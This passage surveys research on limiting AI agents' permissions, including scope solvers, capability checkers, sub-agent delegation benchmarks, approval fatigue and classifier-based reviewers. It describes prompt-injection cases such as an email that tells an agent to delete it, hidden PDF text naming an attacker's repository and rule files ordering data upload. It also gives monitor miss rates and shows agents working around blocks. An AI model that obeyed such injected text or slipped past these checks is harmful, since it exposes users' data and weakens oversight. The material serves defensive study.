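MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions from a service's documentation, which lists the OAuth scopes that allow each method. If scope A allows only some of the methods that scope B allows, MiniScope places A below B in a hierarchy. Scope names are a poor guide to this order. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the one for reading public events, but it allows fewer methods.

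When a user makes a request, the agent first submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. Let x(v) be 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if not. A solver then finds the selection that minimizes

Σ cost(v) · x(v),

on condition that at least one selected scope allows each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always give the smallest set of permissions for the task. Suppose scope A allows the first of two planned calls and has a privilege score of 3, while scope B allows both and has a score of 10. Choosing separately selects A for the first call and B for the second, for a total of 13, even though B alone would be enough, with a total of 10. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached by more than one route through the scope hierarchy.

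MiniScope prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and blocks calls outside the approved scopes. The solving and checking added 1% to 6% to the running time.

Zhu and colleagues also gave language models the same plans and permission tables and asked them to choose the scopes. On synthetic requests for ten real applications, the proprietary models matched the solver in 70% to 83% of cases and the open models in 20% to 34%. GPT-5's choices allowed 3% to 12% more methods than the solver's, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 28% to 119% more. Newer models would probably do better, but a solver already gives the exact answer with little computation.

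That answer is exact only for the chosen weights. A scope that allows one method for deleting files has a lower weight than a scope that allows ten methods for reading them, although most users would consider deletion more dangerous. Developers can choose other weights, but then they have to judge how dangerous each scope is.

The larger limitation is that MiniScope minimizes permissions for a plan written by the untrusted agent, and that plan may go well beyond what the user asked for. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the solver correctly determines that the new plan needs full access to Gmail. The attack then fails only if the user refuses to grant that access.

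### Models that infer permissions from the request

A model can work out the permissions a task needs from the request. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 terminal tasks. The model receives an instruction and a description of the environment, and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Programs then checked whether the task could succeed under the model's policy, and whether an attack could succeed under it.

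Leading models often wrote policies that left out files a later step required and also allowed access to sensitive files that no step used. Telling a model to be stricter or more generous would therefore fix one error but worsen the other. Extra reasoning did not help either. It made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake, either a broad policy that exposed sensitive files or a tight one that broke the task.

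Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into two stages. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists every permission it might need, which reduces the number of missing permissions. It then checks how sensitive each permission is and whether the task justifies it, which reduces the number of unnecessary ones. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often for every model. But because the same model performs both stages, it may repeat a mistake when it reviews its own list.

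IntentCap puts ordinary code in charge of the final decision. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, start from the observation that an agent reads several kinds of text and that each should influence only some parts of an action:

| Kind of text | What it may determine |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The goal, the selected items, the destinations and the approvals |
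| Workflow instructions, such as a skill | The steps to follow |
| Tool descriptions | Which functions exist and how to call them |
| Files, tool results and other material met during the work | Observed values, such as the contents of a table |

Suppose a user asks an agent to extract the tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue in a named GitHub repository. A model proposes a lease, a short-lived permission to open one issue, with the repository's name copied from the request. A checker confirms that the name appears in the request and that the lease stays within the authority the user gave. The call can run only after this check, and the lease expires after one use. If hidden text in a PDF names an attacker's repository, the model may propose that repository instead. The checker then refuses the lease because the name is not in the user's request. It would also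 catch an innocent mistake, such as the model taking a table heading for a repository name.

Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. In a separate test of usefulness, it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions. These results depended on distinguishing between kinds of text. When the researchers treated all four kinds of text as one trusted source, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused.

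Replaying recorded events tests the checker's logic but not how well it withstands an attacker who adapts to it. Zheng and colleagues leave adaptive attacks, complete attacks on a running agent and how long enforcement takes to future work. The design also works best when the user names who or what the task involves. "Settle this week's invoices" doesn't include a payee, so the checker would have nothing to match a payment against unless the manager also authorized a way of selecting payees, such as the company's supplier list.

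### Aletheia: removing a permission and trying again

Experiments can partly settle whether a task needs a permission. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests rule files, which many code repositories include to describe the project's conventions to coding agents. An attacker can add instructions to these files. In the main example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the rule file includes an instruction to upload an archive to an outside computer first.

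Aletheia has a model translate the rule file into separate permissions, which here are reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the outside computer. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all three permissions, then repeats it from the original project once for each permission, with that permission removed. The rule file doesn't change, so the agent still sees the instruction to upload the archive. SkillScope, by Wu and colleagues, instead removes the action itself.

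Let C be the full set-up and C₋ₚ the set-up without permission p. Let A(C) be the access that C allows, and let Y and Y₋ₚ be the programs the agent produces in each. Aletheia classifies p as unnecessary if

Y passes the tests, Y₋ₚ passes the tests, and A(C₋ₚ) ⊊ A(C).

The last condition matters because permissions overlap. Removing permission to read the archive has no effect if the agent still has permission to read the whole folder that contains it, so a successful run would not show that the task can be done without access to the archive.

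With n permissions, this takes n + 1 runs. Shi and colleagues tested the method on 314 malicious rule files and 85 harmless ones, using GPT-5.5. They flagged a file if at least one of its permissions was unnecessary. The method detected all 314 attacks and wrongly flagged three harmless files. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

Every test used the same task, renaming a function, which makes the perfect detection rate less impressive because few attacks would request anything that task requires. A harmless rule about publishing a finished program could also look excessive, since renaming does not involve publishing. The false alarm rate may have been low partly because the sandbox already allowed ordinary development work, so many harmless rules added no access to remove.

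The method can show that a permission was unnecessary but not that one was needed, because a run with less access may fail for other reasons, such as a bad plan or a lack of time. It also may not be possible to remove all the permissions it classifies as unnecessary. An agent with two editing programs, for example, can do without either of them as long as it keeps the other. Removing permissions one at a time, and keeping each removal that works, would give a set that passes the tests, but a different order of removal might give a smaller set.

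For many tasks, rerunning also requires a realistic copy of the task's environment. The invoice company would need a simulated bank, because it could not pay Harbour Paper several times just to test the payer. It would also need tests that check that the payment went through and that nothing else changed.

### How managing models equip their sub-agents

When one agent starts another, the managing model usually chooses the new agent's permissions during the work. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models do this. In 41 scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering, a managing model creates sub-agents and gives each one a set of tools and a list of files or folders it can access. The manager has to delegate because it can read only text and reach only part of the workspace. Some folders are irrelevant decoys. Every manager uses the same sub-agent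 models, which makes the managers easier to compare.

Workspace-permission precision is the number of files a sub-agent opened divided by the number it could open. Tool-permission precision is the corresponding share of tools. No manager among the twelve tested reached 50% for files:

| Managing model | Tasks completed | Tool precision | Workspace precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 49.2% |
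| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 79.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.5% | 76.4% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 73.9% | 46.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.5% | 22.4% | 11.7% |

The managers did much better when the right choice was clear-cut. At least 92% of the time, all but GLM-4.7-Flash avoided giving read-only sub-agents tools that make changes. Choosing among files was harder, probably because the manager has to predict where the answer is. Xiong and colleagues found no sign that broader grants helped complete tasks, but they did not test this by running the same manager with narrower and broader grants.

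These scores measure which permissions sub-agents used, not which they needed. A manager gets perfect workspace precision if its sub-agent opens every file it can reach, but a lower score if the sub-agent finds the answer in the first file and stops. The scores also don't measure whether sub-agents had too few permissions. Attempts to open forbidden files are a rough sign of this, and they ranged from 0.48 per sub-agent under GPT-5.5 to 11.44 under GLM-4.7-Flash, with 5.78 under DeepSeek V4 Pro. But some of those attempts may have been for files the sub-agent didn't need.

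A training method from November 2026 improved these scores considerably. *From Procedures to Permissions* uses agent skills as teaching material, because a skill often describes which tools and files each step requires. The method has four stages:

1. A model, GLM-5.2, reads a skill and invents a concrete task, with a procedure that lists the tools and files for each step.
2. A teacher agent follows the procedure, delegates some steps and gives each sub-agent the listed access.
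3. A model that has not seen the procedure judges the run. Of 4,413 runs, 2,871 passed.
4. The researchers train another model on those runs with the procedure removed, so it has to learn to infer the permissions from the task.

On ClawArena-Team, the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved in three respects:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace precision | 35.4% | 59.5% |
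| Tool precision | 59.9% | 73.3% |
| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% |

Training the model on the same amount of data from two other collections, which taught cooperation or tool use but not permissions, lowered its workspace precision to between 22% and 24%. This suggests that the content of the examples mattered, not just the extra training. The model trained on permissions had higher workspace precision than Claude Fable 5 did in the original study, but it completed far fewer tasks.

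About 40% of the files it granted still went unused. The training examples may also grant more access than their tasks need. The judging model checked that each sub-agent stayed within its permissions, but the published criteria do not include whether those permissions were broader than necessary. Wu and colleagues also found that skills can contain instructions to do more than the user asked, and a procedure based on such a skill could train the model to grant the extra access.

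### When the policy writer can be misled

The main objection to having a model write the policy is that the text that misleads the agent could also mislead the policy writer. For example, an invoice might lead it to give the payer permission to pay the attacker's account. The enforcement point would then correctly enforce a policy that the attacker had in effect written.

A model can also write a bad policy when no attacker is involved. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate that decides which records a person in a given role may retrieve. With labels written by people, it made the right decision on all 2,520 test requests. When models supplied the labels, the gate wrongly released 9 to 64 records and wrongly refused 26 to 100 of the 259 permissible requests (10% to 39%). Every error came from the labels, since the gate worked as before.

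One reply to the objection is to write the policy before any model reads untrusted material. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies this to coding agents. A model uses the user's request and the names of the project's files to predict which permissions the task will require. It does not see the files' contents or any tool's output. Ordinary code then turns the prediction into an upper limit on permissions for the whole task. A sub-agent may receive only a subset of the permissions within that limit, even if a malicious file has since misled the agent that starts it.

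Writing the policy before the model opens any files protects it from text the agent reads later, but the model then knows less about the task and may omit access to a settings file that only the code mentions. If the agent can later ask for more permissions, untrusted text can influence that request. The material the model sees first is not always safe either, because users sometimes paste text from elsewhere into a request, and an outsider who contributes files to a project can choose their names. Surapani and colleagues add that a request can be ambiguous about which permissions it implies, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.

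Another protection is a fixed ceiling on permissions that the model can only narrow, just as the holder of a macaroon can only narrow its permissions. Even a completely misled model cannot grant anything outside the ceiling. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* combines a ceiling for each role, a classifier that selects what the current task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations.

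The ceiling limits how many excess permissions a misled model can grant, but the model can still grant anything within it, such as permission for a payment to the wrong listed supplier. It can also propose too few permissions and stop the work. Someone still has to set the ceiling, usually by hand and for many tasks at once.

Permission ceilings set separately for each agent can also combine to allow more than the company intended. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. Parisel's method maps which agents can exchange messages or write something another agent reads. If a connection spans enough of the organization to pass a threshold set by the company, the method counts the second agent's permissions toward the first agent's reach. This probably overstates the danger, since a possible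 connection is not evidence that one agent can command another. But reviewing agents one at a time could miss the connection.

A rule can also check the model's proposal, as IntentCap's checker does. This works only if the system has correctly labeled the source of each piece of text. The system can usually determine the source from where the text appears, since anything in a tool's response came from that tool. Such a rule can confirm that a payee's name came from the manager, but not that the company owes that payee money.

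Pasted text is harder to label. Suppose the manager copies a supplier's email into the request and adds "pay this one". The email might contain the right account number or an attacker's. IntentCap's prototype does not let pasted text determine a destination. This blocks payment to an attacker, but also blocks a genuine payment if the account number appears only in the email.

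## What enforcement costs in completed work and human attention

If a policy leaves out a permission that a task needs, the agent fails or looks for another way to do the task. If the policy requires a person to decide, it takes up that person's attention. Unfinished work and interruptions are larger problems than the overhead of the check itself, which is usually small, as it was for MiniScope.

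### Twelve coding agents under three policies

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the first of these costs for twelve coding agents, each a model together with the program that runs it. Their tool, Boundary-Bench, adds operating system restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each agent tried every task three times under each policy:

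| Policy | Account | Network | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Administrator | Open | Open |
| Non-root | Ordinary user | Open | Open |
| Strictest | Ordinary user who cannot gain further privileges | 205 listed domains | Read-only outside a small workspace |

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they encountered them only as ordinary errors, such as a rejected web request. Under the strictest policy, all twelve completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. These five show the range:

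| Model | Success, control → strictest | Change in points | Cost of 89 tasks, control → strictest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% → 74.2% | −9.7 | $45.59 → $58.88 | +29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% → 74.9% | −7.1 | $46.20 → $123.49 | +167% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% → 65.2% | −12.3 | $215.26 → $290.11 | +35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% → 55.1% | −18.3 | $113.89 → $138.21 | +21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 53.9% | −18.0 | $13.28 → $15.41 | +16% |

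Seven of the 89 tasks are impossible under the strictest policy. One, for example, requires installing a program in a directory that the policy makes read-only. Without those seven, the losses range from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. The outcomes on the other 82 tasks, averaged over all twelve agents, were:

| Outcome | Control | Non-root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
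| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights alone caused about three quarters of the loss. When restricted, the agents usually kept working instead of giving up, until time ran out or they produced something wrong, so a company that tightens a policy will mostly see slow failures and bad results.

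### Why the most successful agent can lose the most efficiency

To find the source of the added cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per policy on each of two tasks. The median cost roughly tripled on both, and failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The researchers attributed almost all of the cost increase to workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source after the usual installation failed.

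An agent that keeps trying workarounds will therefore complete some tasks that other agents fail, but every failed attempt adds to its cost. Grok 4.5's costs fit this explanation. Its total cost for the seven impossible tasks rose from $1.28 under the control policy to $47.85 under the strictest, which accounts for 60% of its overall cost increase. Stopping sooner on those tasks would have saved most of that money without reducing the number of tasks it completed.

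Agents can also preserve success by means other than persistence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 both completed 79.3% of the 82 possible tasks, but Sol's costs rose by 24% and Grok's by 68%. The software around the model also matters. Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points in its usual program and 13.9 in OpenAI's Codex.

A company should be able to predict much of the lost work and added expense before it runs an agent, by testing whether its known procedures still work under the new policy. In 50 of the tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy, and the agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. In the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and costs rose to about 2.6 times their former level.

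The study measures the losses from a general lockdown, not from least privilege. The tasks assume an unrestricted machine, and the researchers deliberately did not allow the web addresses that particular tasks needed. Permissions fitted to each task would have included those addresses and reduced the losses, at least in completed work. The study also uses only one benchmark, with three attempts per task, and doesn't measure how much harm the restrictions would prevent.

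### What a 93% approval rate shows

Asking a person for approval can allow a task to continue when a fixed policy would block it, but people have limited attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Anthropic interprets this as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

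The approval rate alone cannot establish that. Let q be the share of requests that are dangerous, a the share of safe requests that the user approves, and c the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses. Then

approval rate = (1 − q)a + q(1 − c).

Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous and the user approves 97% of the safe ones. The overall approval rate is 96.0% if the user catches every dangerous request and 97.0% if the user catches none. The approval rate alone barely distinguishes these two cases.

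A better test is to show people a request they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of fatigue. The low overall rate is harder to apply to ordinary work because the testers used a test environment with none of their own files at risk.

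People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, while 94.1% of the necessary actions went ahead. They read short descriptions in plain language, which are probably easier to judge than shell commands, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether that explains the better result.

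Even someone who reads a permission prompt carefully can miss a danger that it doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command to build a program. It looks harmless, but running the command could let a malicious component in the project read the user's access keys.

Developers' own accounts suggest that they ration their attention to permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges.

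The problem of people overlooking permission prompts is older than AI agents. Salerno and colleagues cite research that found Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them, and other work that found people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock recalls that Windows User Account Control asked for confirmation so often that people stopped noticing the prompts.

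### Replacing the prompt with a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Fixed rules let through actions such as reading files and editing them inside the project. A model-based classifier judges most other actions, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for its own request. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first one flagged. Anthropic published these error rates:

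| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real cases) | Excessive actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The rate also evidently depends a great deal on the cases chosen. The classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, while an outside test that Tu and Tu cite found a miss rate as high as 81%.

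Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe. Codex normally works in a sandbox, and the reviewer decides whether an action may go outside it. Their illustration from internal use starts with 10,000 actions:

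| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The reviewer approved 99% of them, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users. Yet in synthetic tests it refused 90.3% of excessive actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, so a reviewer can approve most requests and still be fairly careful.

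A classifier of this kind is an enforcement point, but it offers no guarantee because its decisions come from another model. Anthropic argues for firm access boundaries such as sandboxes because any probabilistic defense will miss something. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating their reviewer as a guarantee of security.

Referring a doubtful action to a person doesn't necessarily stop it either. In one group in Yan's study, a model handled routine approvals and passed all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

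### Designs that ask for less

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could barely see or control. Several designs try to avoid that choice.

A refusal can help a blocked agent continue its work by giving a reason or a next step. If the invoice team's reader agent tries to send a payment, the enforcement point could answer, "This agent cannot make payments. Report the invoice to the coordinator." OpenAI's reviewer gives a reason when it refuses, and in internal use Codex then found an acceptable solution more than half the time. Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer route and not to get around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

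The agents in Boundary-Bench got no such guidance. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 blocked requests, and about 62% of all blocked requests went to a destination the agent had already been blocked from reaching. Some of these repeat requests were automatic retries by installation programs. File errors that looked final led to no repeated attempts. This suggests that clear refusals save effort, although nobody seems to have tested the same agent with and without explanations.

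A refusal should also have a clear scope. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had rejected several of an agent's requests and could not tell whether the method it used instead was consistent with the original objection. They suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out any solution that needs the password.

Temporary elevation gives an agent extra permission for one purpose and then takes it away. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a Codex feature in which the agent stays in its sandbox and requests approval for an action that has to cross the boundary. The agent's stated reason helps the reviewer, but the reviewer should compare it with the user's request because the agent wrote it. Silverlock proposes that each approval specify a fixed resource, scope and lifetime, and that anything beyond the task's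 original permission ceiling require a new task. He does not measure how much work this would delay.

Approving a whole task at once replaces many small permission requests with one larger one. The accounts manager could approve a list of the week's suppliers and amounts, and the payment gateway would then enforce that list. People seem to examine plans more critically, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, they may be rejecting plans because the work is poor rather than because it is dangerous.

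Rules set in advance worked less well in Yan's study. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked 97 of 245 excessive actions, or 40%, compared with 60% for the group that approved everything individually. Participants approved two thirds of the prompts they saw for excessive actions, so seeing fewer prompts did not by itself make them more careful.

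The best-supported way to save attention is to let agents take contained or reversible actions without prompting the user. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in internal use. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents matched the usual 99% success rate with fewer interactions. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

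Some actions cannot be undone this way. YoloFS can restore a deleted file but cannot take back a password that has left the machine, so it also controls which files an agent may read. Yao and colleagues calculated that safer defaults for Model Context Protocol tools would produce many more permission prompts. Separating reversible actions from irreversible ones could remove some of them.

### Broad access with monitoring, or no standing privilege

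Those who favor broad access argue that strict controls can backfire. According to Trębacz and colleagues, frustrated users switch to full access or write rules that allow every command beginning with "python". Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. A strict policy can therefore leave agents with more access in practice than a looser one that people keep switched on. Broad access also avoids the failures and workarounds seen in Boundary-Bench.

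Silverlock, writing for the internet company Cloudflare, considers standing privilege itself the hazard. A credential that outlives its task remains available to a thief or a misled agent, as Drift's tokens did. Monitoring may also be too slow, since an agent can read a database table and send it elsewhere before anyone reacts; the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. His design makes each credential expire with its task and, once an agent reads protected data, closes outgoing connections for the rest of that task. Cloudflare sells network security, and the design has no published results, but the argument about speed doesn't depend on either fact.

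The choice depends on what an agent could do that nobody could reverse. Let p be the probability that a limit prevents a loss during a task, L the size of that loss after any recovery, k the extra running cost, d the drop in the success rate, and v the value of a completed task. The limit is worth having if

pL > k + dv.

For GPT-5.6 Sol under Boundary-Bench's strictest policy, k was about $0.15 per task and d was 0.097. If a completed task is worth $20, the policy costs about $2.09 per task, nearly all of it in lost work. If it prevents one loss per 10,000 tasks, it pays for itself when that loss exceeds about $20,900. The $20 and the 1 in 10,000 are invented figures. A production database could easily be worth more than $20,900, unlike a disposable copy of a code repository.

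| Deployment | Better fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding in a disposable copy, with no secrets | Broad access inside a sandbox, with review at the end | The user can discard mistakes |
| Searching public web pages, with no private data | Broad access with monitoring | There is little to steal or damage |
| Reading customer records | Narrow, short-lived access and few outgoing connections | Nobody can recall leaked data |
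| Changing production systems | Narrow access, plus approval for irreversible steps | One error can stop a business |
| Running overnight with powerful credentials | Narrow access that expires with the task | Nobody is there to intervene |

Anthropic's advice is consistent with this division. It recommends auto mode for most coding but advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

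One team can use both approaches. In the invoice team, a sandboxed reader could run commands without approval, while the payer would still need a narrow grant for each payment. The manager could then focus on new suppliers and changed account numbers.
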